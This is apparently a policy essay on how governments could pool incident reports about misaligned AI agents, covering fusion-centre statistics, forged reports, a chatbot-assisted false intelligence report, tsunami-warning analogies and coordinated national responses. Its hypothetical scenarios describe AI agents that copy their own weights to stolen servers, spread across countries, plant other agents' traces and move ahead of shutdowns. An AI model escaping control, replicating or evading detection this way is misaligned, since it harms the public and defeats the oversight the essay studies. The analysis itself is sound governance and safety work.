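Outside the EU, no working channel combines incident reports from several governments. In the hypothetical incident, the developer in country A would have had nothing to report under SB 53, because the agents had not hurt anyone. If A and B were the United States and China, a working channel could have carried a warning between them. But the text that linked the parts of the event was in C, which would have had nowhere to send it.

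## Combining many reports into one picture, accurately and in time

A fusion centre that receives reports from ten governments has to decide how many must agree before it warns anyone. It will miss nearly every real event if it waits for all ten, and most of its warnings will be false if it acts on any single report. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s, mainly for radar, and much of what they found applies to AI incidents.

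### How distributed detection works

*Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended the statistics of detection from one sensor to several in different places. Radar networks motivated much of the work that followed, because sending data was expensive at the time, according to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007). Each sensor reduced its observations to a short message, such as "yes" or "no", and a fusion centre combined the messages using a *fusion rule*. The same mathematics applies to governments, although they would send short messages to protect secrets rather than to save money.

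Tsitsiklis surveys the main results in *Decentralized Detection*. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor should calculate the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable its observation would be during a real event than without one. If the sensor can send only two possible messages, it reports an event when the ratio exceeds a set threshold.

A warning may be worth sending to the centre even when it is probably wrong. For example, a national agency might think there is a 5 per cent chance that a strange login came from a runaway agent. That is too low to justify announcing a runaway agent, but the agency may well be right to tell the centre.

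Chair and Varshney (1986) worked out how the centre should combine the messages. The centre gives each report a weight that depends on the sensor's reliability, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. If all the sensors are equally reliable, this amounts to counting how many sensors report.

The layout of the network also matters. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews networks in which every sensor reports to one centre and networks in which each sensor passes its conclusion to the next. Tsitsiklis finds that long chains of sensors perform poorly, which is a reason to send AI reports straight to the centre rather than through several ministries that each pass on only their own conclusion.

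### Ten monitors

Suppose ten countries each monitor for the same kind of event, such as copies of one model renting machines with stolen passwords. In a week with a real event, each monitor has a 50 per cent chance of catching it. In a quiet week, each has a 2 per cent chance of falsely reporting one. Real events occur in one week in 1,000, or about once in 19 years, and the monitors err independently. All these rates are hypothetical.

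If any one monitor can trigger the alarm, the centre misses a real event only when all ten miss it. It avoids a false alarm only when all ten stay silent in a quiet week. So the chance of detection, *D*, and the chance of a false alarm in a quiet week, *F*, are

*D* = 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

*F* = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

Quiet weeks are so common that false alarms swamp the real ones. If *b* is the share of weeks with a real event, the share of alarms that are true is

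*bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

When *b* is 0.001, this is about 0.5 per cent. The centre would raise nine or ten false alarms a year, and officials would probably stop responding to them long before the first real event.

Now suppose three monitors must agree. The chance that exactly *j* of the ten report is

*C*(10, *j*) × *q*ʲ × (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁻ʲ

Here *C*(10, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* monitors from ten, and *q* is 0.5 during a real event and 0.02 in a quiet week. The centre stays silent if zero, one or two monitors report, so

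*D* = 1 − (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024 = 94.5%

*F* = 1 − (0.8171 + 0.1667 + 0.0153) = 0.09%

About 52 per cent of alarms are now true. A false alarm occurs about once every 22 years, and the centre still catches nearly all real events.

| Reports needed | Real events caught | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | Alarms that are true | Chance of a real event if exactly this many report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
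| 1 | 99.9% | 18.3% | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 0.09% | 52% | 12% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 0.003% | 96% | 87% |

The last column differs from the one before it because it also counts silence as evidence. Each report multiplies the odds of a real event by 25 (0.5 ÷ 0.02), and each silent monitor multiplies them by about 0.51 (0.5 ÷ 0.98). Three reports and seven silences therefore raise the odds about 140 times, from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 7. One report and nine silences lower the odds below 1 in 1,000. The centre should therefore tell its members how many monitors reported, since three reports and four imply very different odds.

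The number of reports needed to raise an alarm depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed event. If a false alarm does harm *A* and a missed event does harm *M*, an alarm is worth raising when the chance of a real event exceeds *A*/(*A* + *M*). If a missed event is 100 times as harmful, this threshold is about 1 per cent, and three reports are enough. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, two are enough, and if the two mistakes are equally harmful, the centre needs four. Members would disagree about these harms, because the country where the developer is based would lose more from a false alarm than most others. But if the centre sends them a probability instead of a yes or no, each government can apply its own threshold, much as the CTBTO's members judge its data for themselves.

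The example assumes that every monitor has a chance of seeing the event, which is often untrue of AI. For weeks after the Medicare breach, only OpenAI held the evidence, so a centre that needed three reports would never have raised an alarm. Weighting the reports helps. Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a break-in by its own agent in a week when one happens, and a 0.001 per cent chance of reporting one that never happened. Its report multiplies the odds of a break-in by 10,000. If nobody else could have seen the event, that one report raises the chance that it happened from 0.1 per cent to 91 per cent.

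### When ten reports count as one

If all ten monitors rely on the same developer's logs, or the same analysis tool, they will all report or all stay silent, so ten reports are no stronger evidence than one. Whether the centre requires one report or ten, it catches half of real events and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of quiet weeks, and only 2.4 per cent of its alarms are correct. Analysts who thought the monitors were independent would take ten matching reports as near-certain proof.

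Tsitsiklis calls the assumption that sensors' measurements are independent fairly restrictive. It fails when sensors share a source of error or when nobody knows in advance what the signal looks like. Both problems arise in detecting misaligned AI activity. In *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with a Fusion Center*, Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar list network security among the fields where sensors' measurements depend on one another. Without independence, simple thresholds may no longer be the best rule, and a better one is much harder to work out.

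Even slight dependence between monitors can make alarms much less reliable. Suppose the ten monitors are independent except that they all install software from one supplier, and in 0.5 per cent of weeks a bad update makes all ten report. If three must agree, the share of alarms that are true falls from 52 to 14 per cent. Requiring a fourth report would raise the share to 96 per cent if the monitors were fully independent, but here it stays at 14. The centre should be suspicious when all ten monitors report, because a bad update is much more likely than ten separate discoveries. In that case, the chance of a real event is only about 0.12 per cent, barely more than in any other week.

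The centre could count separate sources of evidence instead of the number of governments reporting. In the invented incident, a cloud provider in B found an unknown program and volunteers in C found encoded text. Those two observations are stronger evidence than five ministries' readings of one log from A. The centre could also run drills by planting harmless test events and recording which monitors miss the same ones. If monitors often missed the same events, that would show that some members need different tools.

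### Forged and planted reports

If a single report can trigger the alarm, an attacker who controls one monitor can set it off at will. If three monitors must report a threat, the attacker needs to control three of them, or one source that three of them trust. Controlling one monitor still helps the attacker, because only two others then have to report a threat by mistake. In the ten-monitor example, this raises the share of quiet weeks with a false alarm from 0.09 to 1.3 per cent.

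Hiding an event is harder than faking one. An attacker who silences three monitors reduces the chance of detection from 94.5 to 77 per cent, and must silence five to reduce it to 50 per cent. A voting rule that protects against missed events is therefore weaker against forgery.

Several parties might have a motive to fake evidence of a misaligned agent. A company might want regulators to suspend a rival's model, and a government might want to blame another country's developer. Criminals could leave an agent's typical traces to draw attention away from their own break-in, and a misaligned agent could leave another agent's traces for the same reason.

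Digital signatures, like those on the CTBTO's readings, can show that nobody altered a record on its way to the centre, but not that the recorded activity was genuine. A person can rent a server, use a stolen password and leave notes that read like an agent's. Posts on open wikis are especially easy to fake, since anyone can write them. The centre could require at least one report behind every alarm to come from records that outsiders cannot easily write to, such as a cloud provider's bills.

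### A false report about a Chinese ship

Honest errors can be just as dangerous. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that a report had circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

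Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely, found that AI had helped produce the report, and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

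The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes how the US military came close to acting on one unconfirmed intelligence report, as in the example where any one monitor can trigger the alarm. The account comes from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration, since nobody knows how China would have reacted.

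In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, called for the traditional discipline of checking information against multiple sources. But the chatbot had already used two kinds of source, public records and intercepts, and had made one mistake about both. Officials who saw only the finished report may have thought that both kinds of source supported the same conclusion.

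A fusion centre for AI incidents would face the same risk, because it would need AI to read so many logs. If ten national centres used the same model, they might all make the same mistake at the same time. Forwarding could also make one false report look like several. If country A sends a false report to B and C, and both forward it to D without naming the source, D will think it has two confirmations. Originator control and sanitised reports make this more likely, since they often remove the information D would need to notice the duplication. Each report should therefore name any AI that helped to write it and carry a code for its original source, which need not reveal the source's identity.

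### A time budget

Every check takes time, and the activity may grow in the meantime. The table below adds up the delays along the warning chain in two hypothetical cases.

| Step | Slow chain | Prepared chain |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Transmit | 24 | 1 |
| Combine | 6 | 1 |
| Judge | 24 | 4 |
| Announce | 6 | 1 |
| Decide, in the slowest state | 36 | 12 |
| Act, in that state | 24 | 5 |
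| **Total** | **144** | **36** |

If activity doubles at a fixed interval *d*, then over a total delay *T* it multiplies by

2^(*T*/*d*)

The doubling times in the next table are also hypothetical.

| Activity doubles every | Growth over 144 hours | Growth over 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,096 times | 8 times |
| 24 hours | 64 times | 2.8 times |
| 48 hours | 8 times | 1.7 times |
| Week | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

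If an agent's copies doubled every 12 hours, ten copies would become about 41,000 under the slow chain and 80 under the prepared one. Real growth would slow once the agents ran out of machines they could rent or steal, so the largest figures are upper limits. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have grown this way, but reporting has been slow enough for such growth to matter. Over the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's notice to Australia, activity that doubled every week would have grown about 3,700-fold.

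An hour saved at any step has the same effect on the final size of the outbreak. Governments should therefore look for the longest delays, which are seldom in the analysis. If the outbreak doubles every 12 hours, cutting the time to combine reports from six hours to one makes its final size a quarter smaller, while cutting the slowest state's decision time from 36 hours to 12 makes it three-quarters smaller.

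Waiting for more reports improves accuracy but delays the response. In the ten-monitor example, a fourth report raises the chance of a real event from 12 to 87 per cent. If the centre has to wait 12 hours for that report, activity that doubles every 12 hours will be twice as large by the time it arrives. Activity that doubles every week will grow by only about 5 per cent in that time, so the centre can wait and check. If activity doubled every hour, it would double 36 times even with the prepared chain, and only automatic defences could respond in time. Shared warning between governments is therefore most useful for events that grow over days.

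### Why it matters that others know

Once a warning arrives, each government may know about the danger and still not act because it doubts that the others will. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how much common knowledge can matter in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989).

Applied here, his game has two governments, A and B, that can each suspend a widely used model. If there is a danger, both gain by suspending together. But a government that suspends alone loses more than it would have gained from a joint suspension, because its own companies bear the losses while the agents keep running abroad. Danger is less likely than not, and only A can see whether it exists. If it does, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer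 confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

Dozens of messages will usually get through, yet in theory neither government ever suspends the model. Rubinstein's argument starts from the case with no messages:

1. If B has received nothing, there is probably no danger, so B does not suspend.
2. Suppose A has sent one message and had no reply. Either the message got lost, with a chance of 1 per cent, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with a chance of 0.99 per cent. It is slightly more likely that B received nothing and will not suspend, so A does not suspend either.
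3. Suppose B has received one message, and its confirmation has gone unanswered. By the same reasoning, A is slightly more likely to be still waiting for a first reply, and A does not suspend in that case. So B does not suspend.

After the first message, both governments know about the danger, and after the second, A knows that B knows. Each further confirmation adds another level of this knowledge, but no number of confirmations makes the danger common knowledge.

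The first few steps of this reasoning are realistic, since a ministry that receives a private warning may well wait to see whether its allies have received it, take it seriously and mean to act. But few real governments would reason through dozens of steps, and Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a player would refuse to act after 17 messages.

A simultaneous public alert removes the need for confirmations because every government hears it and can see that the others hear it too, which makes the danger common knowledge. But it also reaches criminals and any agents that can read the news, and the centre cannot quietly withdraw it. A conference call that all members must join would create much the same common knowledge among governments without telling everyone else, whereas a hotline between two countries creates none for a third.

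Common knowledge matters most for measures that are worthwhile only if others join in. It matters less for measures such as cancelling stolen passwords on a government's own networks, which help that government whatever its neighbours do. Common knowledge also does not guarantee action. Every government knew that WHO had declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but most still failed to use February to prepare.

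### When a public signal carries too much weight

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), studied people who want to be right but also want to act as others do. Each person has some private information and sees the same public signal. They found that people give the public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies, because it also helps them predict what others will do. The weight is

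*α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*))

Here *α* is the precision of the public signal, *β* is the precision of the private information, and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching others. If the two are equally precise, the public signal gets a weight of 50 per cent when *r* is 0, 67 per cent when *r* is 0.5, and 83 per cent when *r* is 0.8.

If a shared centre announces that a model is out of control, a government whose own investigators have found good evidence that a human attacker is responsible might suspend the model anyway, because it expects everyone else to. If the centre is wrong, all its members could then make the same mistake. Without the centre, some would have been right and the others would have made different mistakes.

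Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can leave everyone worse off. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that, in their model, a small increase in the public signal's precision does harm only if that signal is less than one-eighth as precise as people's private information. Most governments are unlikely to meet that condition because they know very little about AI incidents on their own. The United States and China are the most likely exceptions, since they have the leading developers and large intelligence services.

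The centre can limit the problem by publishing how uncertain it is and giving members enough of the evidence to reach their own view. It should also collect members' assessments before it announces anything, because a government that agrees afterwards may only be repeating the alert.

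## Separate responses to a shared warning

Governments that receive the same alert will respond at different speeds, and some may not respond at all. How much this matters depends on how their efforts combine. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, describes three ways this can happen, and Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies similar categories to international problems.

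| How efforts combine | Protection everyone gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One capable actor is enough | The largest single effort | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Efforts add up | The total of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| The least-defended member decides | The smallest single effort | Eradicating smallpox |

Hirshleifer illustrated the third type with a low-lying island where each owner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods the whole island, however high the other walls are.

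One event can involve more than one type. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address before doing any damage. He registered the address, which stopped most of the spread worldwide. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Each organisation that installed it reduced the total number of machines WannaCry could infect, but too few had done so.

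### Who can stop a misaligned agent

| Response | How efforts combine | Within one jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer stops its own system | One actor is enough, if every copy depends on the developer's servers | Usually |
| Cloud providers close the agents' accounts | One provider is enough for copies on its own machines; the least careful provider decides if agents can move | For one provider, often; for all of them, no |
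| Operators patch the software that agents exploit | Efforts add up | No, but each operator can act without asking anyone |
| States act against copies on foreign machines | The least-defended state decides, if copies can spread again from there | No |

The first response is the quickest and needs the least cooperation. OpenAI could have ended the Hugging Face intrusion by itself because it was running the agents, and the United States could have ordered it to do so. But no developer can recall an open-weight model, or one that has copied its own weights to a stolen server. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

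A large cloud provider can close the agents' accounts in every country where it operates. But if the agents then move to a smaller company that never checks its customers, the closures only delay them.

Patching is slow because it depends on thousands of organisations, but each one that patches its software, such as a hospital, is safer even if the others do nothing. Governments therefore mostly need to tell operators what to patch and help those that can't afford it.

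The fourth response is the hardest. Police can seize a server in their own country if a court allows it, but many governments would regard the same action by foreign officials as a violation of sovereignty. Somebody has to persuade the host state to act, or to let others act for it. Separate responses are therefore least likely to be enough against copies that have already spread abroad.

### Why the Pacific tsunami centre stopped issuing warnings

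Tsunami warning in the Pacific is a long-running example of countries responding separately to a shared warning. The US government's Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii has sent alerts to other countries since 1965. The system it serves now has 46 members.

Until 2014 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center placed each threatened country under a "watch" or a "warning". The *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014), from UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, which coordinates the system, explains why the centre stopped. Its label sometimes conflicted with the level a government had set for itself, which caused confusion, and each state is responsible for its own people's safety. The old procedures were also extremely cautious, so most places under a warning never had a destructive wave.

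Since 1 October 2014 the centre has sent forecasts of wave height instead, in four bands: below 0.3 metres, 0.3 to 1 metre, 1 to 3 metres, and above 3 metres. Better computer models made these forecasts possible. A government can use them to clear the beaches on one coast and evacuate another. McCreery (2014), the centre's director, announced in *Changes to the Tsunami Threat Message* that member states had asked for the change. New Zealand's Ministry of Civil Defence (2014) told the public that each country's national centre alone would now decide whether to declare a warning.

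The centre publishes a text bulletin but emails its detailed maps only to an official contact in each country, because members feared the public would misread them. The US National Weather Service tells governments that they may use the material as their main guidance or as a supplement to their own. A centre for AI incidents could copy most of this arrangement. It could forecast how many machines a group of agents might reach in each country, say how confident it was in the forecast, and let each government decide whether to call the situation an emergency.

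### What countries did after the Kamchatka earthquake

At 23:24 UTC on 29 July 2025, an earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The tsunami warning centre sent its first message ten minutes later, with an estimated magnitude of 8.0 and no forecast of wave heights. The true magnitude was 8.8, so the earthquake released about 16 times as much energy as the first estimate implied. The centre issued a forecast for the whole Pacific at 01:07 the next day and sent the last of its 24 messages 26 hours after the earthquake.

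The comparison below draws mainly on the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025), a draft assessment based on a survey of members. The geologist Lori Dengler's *A closer look at the Kamchatka tsunami* (2025) adds details on Japan, Chile, Ecuador and Russia. The figures for Hawaii also draw on The Watchers' *Tsunami waves up to 1.7 m (5.7 feet) recorded in Hawaii* (2025).

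| Place | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Seismic station contacted the emergency department within 5 minutes; 300 people left the port of Severo-Kurilsk | Water reached 19 m on a nearby island; harbour damaged; no casualties from the tsunami |
| Japan | Told over 2 million people to evacuate within minutes; 24,891 counted as evacuated | Waves over 0.6 m in many places; one death and 21 people hurt or ill during the evacuation |
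| Hawaii | Evacuated coastal areas before the first waves, which took just under 6 hours to arrive | Waves up to 1.7 m; no significant damage or casualties |
| Chile | Evacuated hundreds of thousands of people; closed schools and beaches | Waves up to 1.1 m |
| Ecuador | Suspended all maritime activity in the Galápagos | Waves up to 1.0 m |
| Fiji | Announced no immediate threat after about 35 minutes, then a watch after 2¼ hours | Cancelled the watch after 11 hours |
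| Solomon Islands | First found no threat, then monitored waves elsewhere | Waves of 0.3 to 0.5 m |
| Australia | Made its own first estimate within 6 minutes; declared no threat | No evacuation |

Most of these differences make sense. Northern Japan had about two hours before the waves arrived, while Chile had most of a day. Chile evacuated Easter Island early because forecasters expected the waves to arrive there first, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia quake triggers tsunami alerts along South America's Pacific coast* (2025). Severo-Kurilsk was safe partly because survivors had rebuilt the town on higher ground after a tsunami destroyed it and killed thousands of people in 1952.

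Several governments also corrected the shared forecast. The centre predicted waves of 1 to 3 metres for the Solomon Islands, whose government later called this a false alarm. A second regional centre, in Japan, had predicted 0.3 to 1 metre, which was about right. Scientists in French Polynesia also thought the Hawaiian centre's forecast was too high and used their own. French Polynesia still evacuated people. The assessment gives a total of 3,094 evacuees, but its figures for individual islands add up to 6,119.

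Separate judgements also caused some trouble. Australia complained that the centre's public messages about a marine threat had made it harder to explain that there was no threat to Australia. The 2014 reform had removed conflicting labels, but people could still read two forecasts.

About half of the countries that answered the survey had acted before the centre's first message reached them. Many had their own seismic stations or used another country's. The centre therefore mattered most to members with few instruments. If AI monitoring developed in the same way, the United States and China would seldom need the shared alert, while countries without AI developers might have few other sources of warning.

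Only 30 members replied to the survey, so it may leave out some of the worst-prepared. It also records that Fiji took 754 minutes (over 12½ hours) to act on the centre's messages, although Fiji's own log in the same document shows a watch within 2¼ hours. The similar delays recorded for Kiribati and Vanuatu may be equally unreliable.

The tsunami itself killed nobody, which is good evidence that governments can share a forecast and respond separately. But each evacuation protected only the people in that country. If Fiji had ignored the alert, the waves in Chile would have been no higher. The case is therefore not evidence that separate responses work when one government's inaction endangers the others, or when a government has a reason to want the threat to continue.

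### Nine states act and one refuses

Suppose 1,000 copies of a misaligned agent are running on rented and stolen machines, 100 in each of ten states. All ten receive the same alert, and nine remove their copies within a day. The tenth, J, refuses because the same system has become very good at running its ports.

| Threat | Effect of J's refusal |
|---|---|
| Copies depend on a developer's servers, and the developer is in one of the nine states | None, because the developer can cut off J's copies too |
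| Copies depend on a developer's servers, and the developer is in J | Decisive, unless the nine can block the connection |
| Each copy does a fixed amount of damage and cannot spread | 10 per cent of the damage continues |
| Copies can spread, and the nine states have only deleted theirs | The copies return |
| Copies can spread, but the nine states have also closed the way in | The copies stay in J unless they find another way out |

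In the second case, J is one of the states most likely to refuse, because it hosts the developer and gets jobs, tax revenue and perhaps military advantage from the system.

The damage in the third case depends on where the copies are. If J had hosted half of them, half of the damage would continue, even though J is only one of the ten states.

In the fourth case, if J's 100 copies double every day, there will be 1,000 again after 3.3 days, because 2^3.3 is about 10. If J had hosted only 10 copies, this would have taken 6.6 days, so removing 99 per cent of the copies instead of 90 per cent gains a little over three days. In the last case, the nine states have used the time to repair the software that the agents exploited. J's copies cannot take over the same machines again, but they may still send fraudulent messages abroad, much as Ebola cases kept arriving from the DRC in countries that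 had contained the disease.

Patching can therefore make J's refusal much less important, but not against every AI threat. If the agents can keep finding new flaws, or the copies in J are designing a weapon, the nine states cannot protect themselves by patching their own computers.

J's refusal may be rational. Suppose its copies do 100 units of harm, spread evenly over the ten states, and are worth 20 to J. J bears only 10 of the harm, so it gains 10 by letting them run, while the others lose 90. If the others paid J between 10 and 90 to shut the copies down, both sides would be better off. But paying would reward J for holding out and give other states a reason to do the same next time.

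The nine could also impose sanctions or cut J's network connections, though cutting them would hurt innocent businesses. An attack on J's data centres might remove the copies, but it could also end J's cooperation with monitoring, as the strikes on Iran ended Iran's. J might also be right, since the alert could be a false alarm, and J would then be the only state that had kept its ports running.

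### What states can agree in advance

Governments could agree on *triggers*, conditions under which each will take a certain step without further debate. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends national emergency powers that activate automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system for a limited time and open international channels, subject to courts and transparency rules. Chatham House also suggests drafting agreements before a crisis. For example, the United States and others had a draft on phasing down HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments were ready to adopt the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

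The Institute for Security and Technology has a scale of five warning levels that states could use as triggers for action. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in live use. States might agree to preserve logs at Level 2, freeze suspicious accounts at Level 3 and suspend the model at Level 4. They would still have to agree on which level an incident had reached.

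China already has its own severity scale for incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidelines from September 2025 that set out four levels of severity and ten categories of incident. The guidelines divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers also commit in advance to specific safety measures they would take if a model became dangerously capable. For example, a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release.

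These ideas would make some incidents less likely, but they offer little guidance on what several governments should do during one. Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Still, developers in China, Europe and the United States increasingly write down such thresholds, which gives governments something to compare when they negotiate a common trigger.

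Temblor's *2025 Kamchatka tsunami triggered rapid insurance payout in the South Pacific* reports that Pacific island states' disaster insurance pays out as soon as the Hawaiian centre forecasts a tsunami of more than 1 metre, whatever wave arrives, and pays three times as much for a forecast of 3 metres. Dengler adds that the government must also have taken appropriate action. A state can therefore evacuate a coast without worrying that it will bear the whole cost if the wave is small. A similar fund for AI could repay a poor country that shuts down a data centre after a shared alert. Donors would have to accept paying for false alarms, and J would probably want more than its costs.

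Mutual assistance helps governments that are willing to act but lack the means. Under a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, a state can ask others for experts and equipment, and it keeps overall control of their work on its territory. Chatham House proposes rapid-response teams for AI, starting with allies' AI institutes because they already trust one another. But a technician who can remove a hostile agent from a ministry's network can also read the ministry's files, so China and the United States are unlikely to invite each other's teams.

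A state could also consent in advance to specified help. The United States and Liberia made such an agreement in 2004 for ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If one country asks to board a ship registered in the other and gets no answer within two hours after the other acknowledges the request, it may assume permission. An AI version might let a partner disable copies of a named program if the host country's emergency office had not replied in time. The agreement would need to forbid copying data and to exclude hospitals and power stations, where a mistake could kill people. It would help when a country's officials were asleep or overwhelmed, but a government that expected to refuse such requests would not sign it.

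Exercises can reveal such problems before a crisis. The Pacific centre ran its old and new messages side by side for more than 17 months before the change in 2014, and members practised with the new ones in two international drills. AI has nothing comparable so far. RAND, a US research organisation, runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which players act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend an American response to an AI crisis. In a separate report for RAND, Somani and colleagues recommend regular training for developers and better international coordination. A useful next exercise would put officials from several countries in separate rooms, give them the same alert and measure how long each took to close an account.

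Triggers, assistance, prior consent and exercises can all help states that are slow, poor or unprepared respond faster, but apart from payment, they give J little reason to change its decision.

### One command or many

Unlike a tsunami, an AI agent might follow the news and target the least prepared country. If country A shuts down its copies on Monday, copies elsewhere could learn of it and move before country B acts on Tuesday. Country C might delete evidence that country D needs to find the remaining copies. A single command could act everywhere at once, protect the evidence and overrule a country that disagreed. Supporters of a single command can argue that nine excellent national responses out of ten would still be a failure if the AI could recover from one refuge and do irreversible harm.

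A simple calculation supports separate responses. Suppose any government or world body has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly failing to act, and the governments err independently.

| Threat | Chance that one world body fails | Result with ten separate governments |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them could stop it | 10% | All ten fail about once in 10 billion cases |
| Efforts add up | 10%, and then nobody acts | One government in ten fails on average |
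| The least-defended member decides | 10% | At least one fails in 65% of cases |

The last figure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, which assumes that governments err independently. Real governments would not, since they would all have read the same alert and would watch one another. The table therefore overstates the benefit of separate responses in the first row and their danger in the last. It also assumes that the world body can act inside any country, including a nuclear power that objects.

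Separate decisions look better when the mistake is to act on a false alarm. If a world body wrongly shut down a widely used model, every hospital and bank that depended on it would lose access on the same day. If ten governments decide separately, some will probably wait, and the others can learn from them that the model was harmless. In the Kamchatka case, the Solomon Islands might have moved people inland for waves of half a metre if the Hawaiian centre could have ordered evacuations. Evacuations can also cause harm, and the only death in Dengler's account resulted from one.

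There is a reasonable case for a single command against agents that can recover from one refuge, and a stronger case for separate national decisions against most other threats. In the first hours, nobody may know which kind of threat they are facing. Governments could start by repairing software and preserving logs, which are useful in either case and do little harm if the alarm is false.

Governments can also act at the same time without a common command. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers. Each force acted under its own country's law, and Europol, the EU's police agency, helped coordinate the operation. The takeover worked, but criminals had rebuilt the network by November.

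Smallpox is the most encouraging case, because it was eradicated even though one infected country could have reinfected all the others. WHO could not compel anyone, but it coordinated national vaccination campaigns, to which the Soviet Union and the United States both contributed heavily. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. But the final campaign took ten years, and no government gained from letting smallpox spread among its own people, whereas J gains from keeping its copies running.

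## Whether a shared detector becomes a central authority

A centre that only watches and warns has some power over governments and companies, even though it cannot arrest anyone or switch off a data centre. Its power comes from the decisions somebody has to make about what it looks for, when it raises an alarm, whom it blames and whom it tells first.

### Four powers that need no orders

Whoever chooses what the centre monitors influences who comes under suspicion. If it monitors commercial cloud providers but not military data centres, it will find many incidents at companies and none in the armed forces, and readers of its reports may conclude that companies' AI agents are more dangerous.

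The threshold for an alert can favour some countries over others. If the centre issues an alert only when an agent has entered systems in three countries, an agent could break into a thousand American firms without triggering one, while an agent that moved from Belgium to Luxembourg and Germany would trigger one.

Naming the responsible party can do the most immediate damage. If the centre announces that the agents on a bank's servers ran on a particular company's model, that company may lose customers the same day. Those customers may not return even if investigators later find that criminals had hijacked the agents.

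Early access to the data is also valuable. For example, AI agents might be exploiting an unknown flaw in hospital software. If the centre tells five founding members on Monday and everyone else on Wednesday, the five can fix their own hospitals' software first. Their intelligence services could also spend those two days using the flaw against the other members.

Even if a centre issues no verdicts, it may still have some control over who learns what first, as WHO does. WHO generally keeps a government's outbreak report from other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease has crossed a border, or found some other urgent reason to share the report. This confidentiality encourages governments to report, but until WHO shares the report, its staff may know of a danger that most governments don't.

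### How warning could turn into command

The argument that these powers add up to authority has three premises:

1. States come to rely on the detector and let their own monitoring decline.
2. Its alarms create pressure to act, so governments follow its advice even though they don't have to.
3. When a response fails, people blame the detector's lack of power and call for a larger mandate.

After a few rounds of this, a body that governments set up to watch for misaligned AI could be giving those governments orders, although none of them intended that at the start.

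The first premise holds mainly for countries with little monitoring of their own, as it did in the Kamchatka tsunami. A shared AI detector would therefore have the least influence over the United States and China, the two countries whose decisions matter most.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, made the second argument about WHO in 2025. He conceded that many of its new rules imposed no legal duty, but argued that many governments would struggle to refuse them in practice. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) rejects most of his other claims, but one of the legal experts it quotes, Ayelet Berman of the National University of Singapore, partly supports this one. Berman said that a government that ignored WHO's recommendations could face international scrutiny and a political backlash.

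Another of the experts, Gian Luca Burci of the Geneva Graduate Institute, gave a good counterexample. WHO did not recommend total border closures or mass lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, yet several states imposed them. An alarm can create strong pressure to act without giving the body that raised it any control over what governments do. Still, a poor country that depends on foreign lenders may find an alarm harder to ignore than a rich country would.

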